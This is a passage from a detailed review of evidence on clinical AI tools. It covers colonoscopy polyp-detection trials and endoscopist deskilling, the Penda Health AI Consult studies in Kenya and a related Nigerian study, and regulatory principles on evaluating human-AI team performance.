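In two early trials that Sánchez describes, the adenoma detection rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058. Later trials found smaller gains on average. Patient Care Online's *AGA Issues Guideline on AI Technology in Colonoscopy* (2025) reports pooled rates of 44.8% with the software and 37.4% without, from 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 participants. With the software, endoscopists find an adenoma in one additional patient for every 13 or 14 colonoscopies.

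Pooling results treats all the products as one. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) analysed eight systems separately in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, a review for the body that advises England's health service on new treatments. Detection was higher with all eight, though the increase wasn't statistically significant for two of them.

The review also covers tandem studies, in which each patient has two colonoscopies in a row. Adenomas found only in the second count as missed by the first. For the five systems with such data, endoscopists using the software missed 34% to 57% fewer adenomas than those without it. This is good evidence that the software helps endoscopists see polyps they would otherwise overlook.

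Most of those polyps are small. In the first of the two early trials, the share of patients with an adenoma of 5 mm or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7%. Downes and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in the detection of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer. Endoscopists who are already good at finding adenomas may gain even less. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a 2026 trial, found no clear increase in the detection rate at centres where it was already high. Endoscopists found more adenomas per patient with the software, but the extra ones were mostly tiny.

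### Smaller gains in routine practice

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, cite a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies and a trial in everyday practice, neither of which found a benefit for experienced endoscopists. Their own study followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics and measured the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. With the AI software, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% among the less experienced endoscopists. Among the experienced ones it went from 28.3% to 26.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance. However, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, mentions a large cluster-randomised study in routine care that did find a gain.

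One possible explanation is that endoscopists knew when they had the software, since none of the trials that Downes and colleagues reviewed was blinded. An endoscopist who expects the software to help may look longer when it is on, or remove a doubtful polyp that she would otherwise leave. The reviewers also mention the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to work differently when they know they are being observed. But extra care in both groups wouldn't create a difference between them, and would more likely shrink one, because careful endoscopists miss fewer polyps that the software could find.

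Selective use could matter too. The Norwegian endoscopists had to switch the software on themselves, and most did so only when they began to withdraw the tube. If software raises the detection rate by eight percentage points but a clinic's endoscopists use it in only half of their colonoscopies, the clinic's overall rate rises by four points. Comparing colonoscopies with and without the software could exaggerate its benefit, because endoscopists may switch it on for patients in whom they expect to find something.

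Some experienced endoscopists may also ignore the marks. Pedersen and colleagues report that some found the software's sound especially disturbing, and that false marks can be tiring, much like false sepsis alerts.

Finally, studies differ in which polyps they count. The Norwegian study excluded polyps under 5 mm, which accounted for much of the gain in detection in the trials, so it could have missed a real increase in tiny adenomas. Whether such an increase matters to patients depends on how many of those adenomas would have become cancer.

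### Three guideline panels

Guideline panels disagreed in 2025 about whether to recommend the software, although they agreed that it raises detection.

- ESGE, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, made a weak recommendation in favour. It expects a small reduction in bowel cancer and in deaths from it, at the price of more overdiagnosis and more follow-up colonoscopies.
- The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* explains that the evidence on cancer and deaths is of very low certainty.
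- A panel convened by *The BMJ*, which shared its review of the evidence with the American panel, recommended against the software, as The Hospitalist reports.

The software's main drawback is that it leads to more procedures. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, endoscopists using the software remove 11% to 39% more polyps that could never have become cancer. Each removal carries a small risk, and a laboratory has to examine the tissue. Patients with adenomas may also have to return sooner for another colonoscopy. In the trials that Downes and colleagues reviewed, the software added at most a minute or two to the procedure.

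No randomised trial has yet shown fewer cancers or deaths with the software. Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025) estimated its effect on both using a microsimulation, a computer model that follows many imaginary people through screening. Any such model has to assume how many cancers doctors prevent by removing the additional adenomas, and that number is the main point of dispute. A panel could reasonably recommend the software if it assumes a modest effect, or reject it if it gives more weight to the known burdens than to the uncertain benefits. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, points to a large study called ACCEPT as the way to settle whether better detection reduces cancer and deaths.

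### Unaided detection before and after AI in Poland

Four Polish centres in the ACCEPT project also supplied the first clinical evidence of deskilling in colonoscopy, where endoscopists did worse without AI after a period of working with it. The centres introduced the AI software in November and December 2021, and from then on it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while endoscopists were getting used to the software.

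The main comparison covered 1,443 patients and 19 endoscopists, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), with declines at all four centres. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't make the fall smaller. The adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89), which would lower a rate of 28.4% to about 21.5%. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News they had expected a small effect at most.

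Detection of the most worrying growths did not fall. Endoscopists found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. There were too few of these growths to rule out a change, but the results suggest that the endoscopists were mostly missing smaller adenomas.

Budzyń and colleagues also draw a conclusion about earlier trials. Endoscopists in such trials usually work both with and without AI. If using the software makes them worse without it, the comparison group does badly and the software looks better than it is. In the Polish data, someone who compared only the two rows after its introduction would see a gain of 2.9 points, although endoscopists with AI were finding adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. (Neither of these differences is statistically significant.)

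### Other explanations for the fall

The automatic switching makes it unlikely that endoscopists chose the patients least likely to have polyps for examination without AI. A more serious weakness is that the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so the effect of anything else that changed that winter could be mistaken for deskilling.

On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national programme of screening colonoscopies, and the four centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier endoscopists may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no record of how long they took. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of cases, and the adjustment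 for age used only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over, although age had a stronger effect on detection than any other factor in the analysis. Because the suspension was nationwide, the researchers could have estimated its effect on detection rates from Polish centres that did not use AI.

The third row of the table also fits this explanation. If waiting-list patients had fewer adenomas, or endoscopists were hurrying, detection would fall on all days, and the software would make up part of the loss on the days it was on. Loss of skill could produce the same three numbers, so the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

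The fall was also larger among the five women endoscopists, whose detection rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women did about a quarter of the colonoscopies but account for roughly two thirds of the total fall. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the centres with the highest initial rates may have fallen the most because of regression to the mean, since an unusually high rate is partly luck and tends to be lower the next time. But this can't easily explain the overall fall, because the four centres weren't selected for having high initial rates.

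Experts read the study differently. A commentary published alongside the study, reported in Healthcare in Europe (2025), calls it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues later described their work as hypothesis-generating. That seems right, because the study can't show that AI caused the fall, but a fall of this size deserves a proper test.

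### Studies that found no loss

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had the software in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with it to 2,356 examined without it over three years. Unaided detection didn't decline, and endoscopists who started with high detection rates kept improving. But endoscopists may have improved through practice over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the software.

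Henry and East also noticed that in the Japanese data, invasive cancer made up 1.8% without the software and 0.7% with it, while high-grade adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer, made up 4.6% and 3.0%. They suggest that the software may distract endoscopists with trivial polyps. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) gives the counts behind the high-grade adenoma percentages as 79 without the software and 72 with it, which is hardly a difference in groups of equal size. The percentages seem to be shares of all the growths found, and finding more small polyps lowers such a share even if endoscopists miss nothing.

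The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss. Endoscopists found 31 without the software and 16 with it, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one comparison in 25. However, the cancers averaged 2 cm across, and an experienced endoscopist seems unlikely to overlook many growths of that size because the software drew a box elsewhere on the screen. The reply attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients, which matching can't remove.

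The Norwegian study tested deskilling more directly. Each endoscopist worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. Together they performed 5,013 colonoscopies.

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7 endoscopists) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 endoscopists) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

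Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding such a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower limit corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling might be temporary, more like a habit of waiting for the software to mark polyps than a lost ability. The Norwegian count also left out polyps under 5 mm, and any loss in the Polish study seems to have been mainly in smaller adenomas. The experienced Norwegians got no measurable help from the software, so they may not have relied on it enough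 to lose any skill. The less experienced ones were still learning, and their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary progress could have offset a loss. Neither study had a group that never used the software.

Using AI could also improve endoscopists' skills. In *Upskilling of Optical Diagnosis Performance Over Time With Computer Assisted Diagnosis Use*, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) studied software that classifies polyps by type, and suggest that endoscopists may learn from its feedback. Detection software draws a box around a polyp to show where to look, which gives endoscopists less to learn from. To find out whether the learning outweighs the loss of skill, researchers would need to randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without a tool and later test all of them without it.

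### How the loss could happen, and whether it matters

In one of the letters responding to the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI. They infer that endoscopists start looking for the software's marks instead of for polyps. Radiologists in the mammography experiment described earlier also searched less when the AI had wrongly classified a mammogram as normal.

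In another letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the change needn't be harmful. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and can give their attention to something else, as happened with calculators. An endoscopist who puts less effort into scanning each frame might put more into exposing the whole bowel lining. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe when hospitals don't preserve the skills staff need if the tool is missing or wrong.

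A hospital might not notice that an endoscopist has lost skill, as an invented example shows. Suppose the software marks 80% of adenomas, the endoscopist would spot 75% by herself, and their misses are independent. If she accepts every correct mark, together they miss 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of adenomas. If her unaided detection rate then falls to 60%, together they miss 0.20 × 0.40 = 8%.

| Adenomas found | Unaided skill of 75% | Unaided skill of 60% |
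|---|---|---|
| With the software working | 95% | 92% |
| With the software off, or for a type of polyp it never marks | 75% | 60% |

Her unaided performance has dropped by 15 points, but joint performance has dropped by only three, and a hospital could easily attribute that smaller drop to a different mix of patients. Patients can expect the 92% only while the software is available, which it won't be if the hospital's system goes down or the manufacturer withdraws the product.

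An unnoticed failure is more dangerous than an outage. When the software is off, the endoscopist knows it and can inspect more slowly. But if an update makes the software worse at recognising flat polyps, for example, the screen looks the same as before, and the only protection is an endoscopist who would have seen the polyps without help. A hospital that keeps a clinician in charge to catch the tool's mistakes therefore depends on a skill that may be declining.

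Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals track detection with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. If the software helps, some real patients examined without it will leave with an adenoma that it would have marked. Recorded or simulated examinations avoid that problem and let a hospital give every endoscopist the same cases. They can't fully replace measurements in the clinic, because an endoscopist who knows she is being tested may search more carefully than usual.

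## AI Consult in Kenya: a trial that measured patients' outcomes

The colonoscopy trials counted adenomas as a stand-in for cancers. Researchers in Kenya instead tested whether patients do better when a language model checks their clinician's notes during a clinic visit. They telephoned patients three days and two weeks after the visit to ask what had happened since.

### A check that runs without being asked

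Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and sees more than 1,000 patients a day. Most of them see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda first tried decision trees built into its medical records. These raised adherence to national guidelines from about 40% to over 90%, but they covered only some common conditions. In February 2024 Penda added AI Consult, which let clinicians click a button to get feedback from a language model. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, so Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background.

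The rebuilt version sends the notes to GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the history, the tests ordered, the diagnosis or the prescriptions. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines and examples of problems that call for each level of alert. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change anything.

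It took several attempts to get the timing of the model's checks right. In an early design, the model checked the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also relaxed the rules for red alerts about incomplete histories. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinicians' work too much.

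### The quality-improvement study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without it. Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* describes the study as one of the largest real-world tests of a language model in primary care and notes that it is a preprint.

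A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows how much lower the error rates were with the tool and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Kind of error | First month | Main period (from 1 March) |
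|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

In the main period, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures and the percentage reductions imply that clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits and treatment errors in about 57%.

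Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement among raters who don't know which group a visit belongs to usually makes a real difference look smaller, so the low agreement isn't a strong reason to doubt the result.

A more important limitation is that the raters saw only what the clinician had written. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asks the right questions but doesn't record the answers gets a poor score, and her score improves if the tool makes her write them down. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits, and their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors (19% and 22%) than the physicians'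 ratings did. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that satisfy a language model.

### Getting clinicians to respond

In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda tracked this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one section was still red at the model's last check. It could calculate the same rate for clinicians without the tool because the model also ran on their notes without showing them alerts. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference.

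Penda then began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic showed others how they used the tool, managers coached clinicians individually, and each clinician learned how her rate compared with her peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors also grew, although the intervals for the two periods overlap. Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable in the first month, so the coaching can't explain all of the improvement.

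Clinicians with the tool also began to write notes that passed the model's first check more often. The share of their visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, but stayed between 45% and 50% in the group without the tool. The clinicians may have become better at their work, or they may have learned to predict what the model would flag.

The study didn't show that patients in the AI group were more likely to feel better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

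### The randomised trial

A mostly different team, including three of the Penda researchers from the first study, then ran a trial with patients' outcomes as its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

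The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51) and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They left out routine check-ups and patients who needed immediate emergency care. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered three kinds of event:

- a return to primary care with unresolved symptoms
- an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care
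- a safety problem, such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death

Neither the callers nor the patients knew which group a patient was in. Two Kenyan family physicians independently reviewed each reported event, and a third decided when they disagreed. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), the sponsor's summary of the plan, had already listed return visits and emergency care as the main things to reduce, so the researchers didn't choose this outcome after seeing the data.

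Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial therefore didn't show that AI Consult prevents treatment failure.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

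The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain this. The likely reason is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, for example because their patients are sicker, the difference in raw rates partly reflects differences between clinics.

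An invented example with two clinics shows how the direction can change:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 54 of 1,500 (3.6%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 105 of 4,500 (2.3%) | 90 of 4,500 (2.0%) |

The tool reduces failures by a sixth at each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients treated with it attended the clinic where failure is common. The trial's statistical model avoids this distortion by giving each clinic its own baseline risk. It also gives each clinical officer a baseline risk, so a few officers with many failures affect the result less than they affect the raw totals.

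The adjusted figure is probably the better estimate, but it doesn't show a benefit that the raw rates missed. It is based on 196 failures across 16 clinics and 103 officers, and its interval is consistent with no effect. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the model behind them pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average.

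The researchers couldn't reach 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. These numbers are small, but they add a little more doubt because the groups differed by only eight failures.

### Why the trial randomised clinicians

If the researchers had randomised patients, the same officer would have had the tool for some patients and not others. A morning alert about a missing blood pressure reading might remind her to take one in the afternoon, which would benefit control patients too. The share of visits that started with a red alert fell, which suggests that clinicians do carry over what they learn.

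Randomising clinicians costs precision, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. The loss is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *ρ* measures how alike one clinician's patients are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). The researchers assumed 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a *ρ* of only about 0.006. Even so, the 9,347 patients in the main analysis give only as much information as about 6,200 individually randomised patients would.

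AI Consult probably still had some influence on the control group. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other. In the earlier study, one clinician said that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". That study's rollout ended four days before the trial began, in nearly the same clinics, so many of the control officers had probably used the tool until the week before. If they remembered what they had learned from it, the trial would underestimate its effect.

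### Why a modest benefit was out of reach

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. They later wrote that the event rate was lower than expected, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, as they had assumed. The problem was the very large effect they had planned for. The width of the final confidence interval suggests that the trial had a good chance of detecting a reduction only if it was at least nearly 40%.

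The quality-improvement study found 13% fewer treatment errors, which suggests how large an effect on treatment failure would have been realistic. If every treatment failure resulted from such an error, and the errors the tool prevented were as serious as the rest, the failure rate would also fall by 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.75%. A trial with the same design effect would need roughly 134,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. The actual reduction could be larger if the tool's alerts prevent the most dangerous errors, or smaller because many failures have nothing to do with the clinician.

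Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer, occurring in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. Two outside academics calculated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these events, and the researchers and their partners decided not to extend the Kenya trial.

### Better notes and mostly unchanged prescribing

The expert panel also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, rating the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. For each of the three, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it. All three results were clearly statistically significant.

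But the trial also looked at specific decisions, and these mostly didn't change.

| Measure | With the tool | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 61 of 145 | 79 of 170 | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Incorrect antimalarial prescription | 6 of 30 | 7 of 29 | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 | 153 of 2,783 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
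| Malnutrition diagnosed in young children | 49 of 130 | 43 of 120 | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |

Three of the four comparisons involve so few patients that they could have missed a large improvement. The blood pressure result is more informative because it covers over 5,500 adults. If the tool greatly improved diagnosis in general, one might expect it to uncover more high blood pressure, which often causes no symptoms. Clinicians with the tool diagnosed it slightly less often, and the interval rules out an increase of more than about 8% in the odds of diagnosis.

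The researchers found that spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the 4 cents doesn't include the cost of building and maintaining the system.

The tool may have improved the notes more than the care, which could explain the mixed results. Officers could copy its suggestions into the record, so a well-argued plan may partly be the model's text. A study in Nigeria directly tested whether better-rated notes mean better care.

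### Notes and patients in Nigeria

In a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied community health workers at two clinics in Kano. Each worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, received a language model's feedback and could then revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The team also tested many patients for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, whether or not anyone had ordered the test.

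The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback improved care in 95% of visits. But the treating doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the error rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be chance. The model's feedback led the workers to add 27 anaemia tests, of which one was positive, although about 11% of the patients screened had anaemia.

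Three academic physicians who hadn't seen the patients rated the notes for 59 of them. They found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. For the same patients, the treating doctors found a difference of 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The team had chosen these patients because the treating doctors' ratings showed serious potential harm or a large change, so the sizes of these differences don't apply to all patients.

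The disagreement was mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians had more training and may have been right to value the model's advice. The treating doctors had spoken to the patients and may have known that more aggressive treatment wouldn't work for them. Either way, the result shows that a gain in the ratings of written notes can largely disappear when the judge has examined the patient. But the health workers in Kano weren't making real treatment decisions, and their tool differed from AI Consult, so more of the gain in the Kenyan ratings may reflect better care.

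### What clinicians did with red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. It then judged how the clinician had responded.

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Response judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
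| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Didn't follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |
| All | 1,000 | 284 (28%) |

The panel judged whether each decision to follow or not follow the advice was clinically justified, so the 72% of responses judged unjustified (716) were not all wrongly dismissed alerts. In 487, the clinician followed some of the model's recommendations, and in 15, all of them. Agweyu and colleagues give no further criteria for "justified".

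The verdicts match adherence so closely that the panel seems to have treated leaving out any part of sound advice as a failing, which is a strict standard. If an alert recommends two tests and a change of drug, a clinician who changes the drug and orders only the more useful test has perhaps done most of what matters. As in reviews of overridden medication alerts, a fair verdict depends on what the clinician knew at the time, and some of that may not be in the record. In the earlier study's survey, a clinician complained that the tool flagged injections as a problem even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

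The 92% also comes from experts who hadn't examined the patients. In Nigeria, where the model's recommendations were compared with the treating doctor's own plan, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plans closer, so workers were only slightly better than chance at picking good ones. Still, the panel's lack of information is unlikely to be the only reason over 90% of the refusals in Kenya looked wrong, and many were probably real under-reliance.

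### Why patients did no better

Agweyu and colleagues offer several reasons why the ratings improved and treatment failure didn't clearly fall.

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the clinician does. The earlier raters found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool, but in the trial, treatment failed for only one patient in 50. Few of those errors can therefore have led to a failure that anyone noticed within two weeks. Some important benefits, such as preventing strokes by treating high blood pressure, would take longer to appear.

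Using treatment failure as an outcome may even make some bad decisions look better. In the quality-improvement study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic may be satisfied with one they don't need. If a tool led clinicians to withhold it, return visits could increase, and some of them might count as failures.

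Clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, and the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Coaching like Penda's might have produced a larger effect. But clinicians at least partly followed 77% of the alerts, so low adherence can't fully explain the result. The trial tested what happens when clinicians get the tool and decide for themselves how to use it, so low adherence isn't a flaw in the trial.

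Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, which Agweyu and colleagues suggest left the tool less room to improve care. This explanation fits the high adherence to guidelines, but not the treatment errors in 57% of visits. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* similarly says that the results may not apply in richer countries, where the standard of care is already high.

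The insensitive outcome and the trial's size probably matter most. A tool that prevented one treatment error in every 14 visits and a tool that improved only the notes could both have produced almost exactly these results. In epocrates, Bilal Mateen, a senior author, says that turning better decisions into measurable benefit is "much more challenging, particularly in everyday primary care". Future trials could instead measure decisions that someone can check independently, such as whether patients with a positive malaria test get the right drug. That would need far fewer patients than counting hospital admissions and would depend less on how well the clinician writes.

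### No safety signal is not proof of safety

According to the paper's discussion section, the lack of observed differences in the trial isn't evidence that the tool is as safe as usual care. But the abstract says that the tool "was safe", and NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) repeats that claim.

Reviewers looked at all 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths) and attributed none to the tool. If an event doesn't occur in any of *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper 95% limit). For 4,693 patients, that is about one in 1,560. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the result is compatible with the tool causing up to roughly 250 serious harms a year.

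Reviewers may also fail to recognise such harm. If a clinician relaxes because she sees a green tick and misses a serious illness, the case looks like an ordinary mistake. Comparing the two groups would reveal the harm, but the comparison is very imprecise. The odds of death or admission with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial can't rule out that the tool nearly doubles the odds.

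*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of the older, on-request version, in which physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They found actively harmful advice in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinician's final notes. In 118 records, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was gone after the model's feedback. The counts don't show which group of errors was more serious. Penda's own staff had found no unsafe advice in an audit of 100 cases from that version's early months. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none would have been less than 1 in 1,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, unless the tool had become less safe.

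Staff reports from the quality-improvement study also included no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. They did include two deaths that acting on its alerts might have prevented. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician didn't have the tool. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had it but may never have seen the alerts, which weren't yet displaying reliably.

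To show that the tool is safe, researchers would need a non-inferiority trial large enough to rule out an unacceptable rise in serious harm. MASAI used a non-inferiority design for interval cancers.

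## What regulators and reporting guidelines require

Whether a developer must test clinicians with a tool before selling it depends on the country, the data the tool uses and the output it gives the clinician.

### The human-AI team principle

In October 2021 the American, Canadian and British medical device regulators jointly published ten principles in the FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. The seventh covers models with a "human in the loop", where a person works with the output. The regulators ask developers to focus on how well the person and the model perform together, not only on how the model performs alone. Two other principles apply the same idea to test plans and to monitoring after release.

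The principles are not binding. The regulators meant them as a foundation for later standards and did not set a minimum for joint performance or require a particular type of study. A developer could claim to follow the seventh principle after a usability test with ten nurses or after a randomised trial.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate, issued its own version in January 2025. Most of its ten principles closely match the earlier ones, and Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, call the two sets practically identical, but the seventh principle is now more specific. In *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), IMDRF wants developers to assess a device in the setting where people will use it, and to consider users' skill, their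 understanding of the model's limitations, over-reliance and foreseeable misuse. It also dropped the condition about a human in the loop and added the device's level of autonomy to the list.

IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) adds under-reliance, alert fatigue and loss of clinical knowledge as risks. It warns that such problems may develop over time and not show up in testing or early use, which would be true of deskilling. For tools that support a clinician's decision, the forum thinks it important that manufacturers consider studies of the human-AI team, but it leaves the choice to them. The draft is neither regulation nor guidance.

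### When the FDA expects a reader study

Most radiology software reaches the American market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For programs that mark possible breast cancers, lung nodules or tooth decay on certain images, a regulation also requires test results showing that the device improves the performance of clinicians who read the images. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives non-binding advice on how to produce these results.

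Manufacturers can run a reader study or a trial in the clinic, though the FDA acknowledges that a trial may need too many patients when the disease is rare. The agency lists design details that could change the result, including when the software's marks appear, what they look like, how many there are and whether readers know which abnormalities the software looks for.

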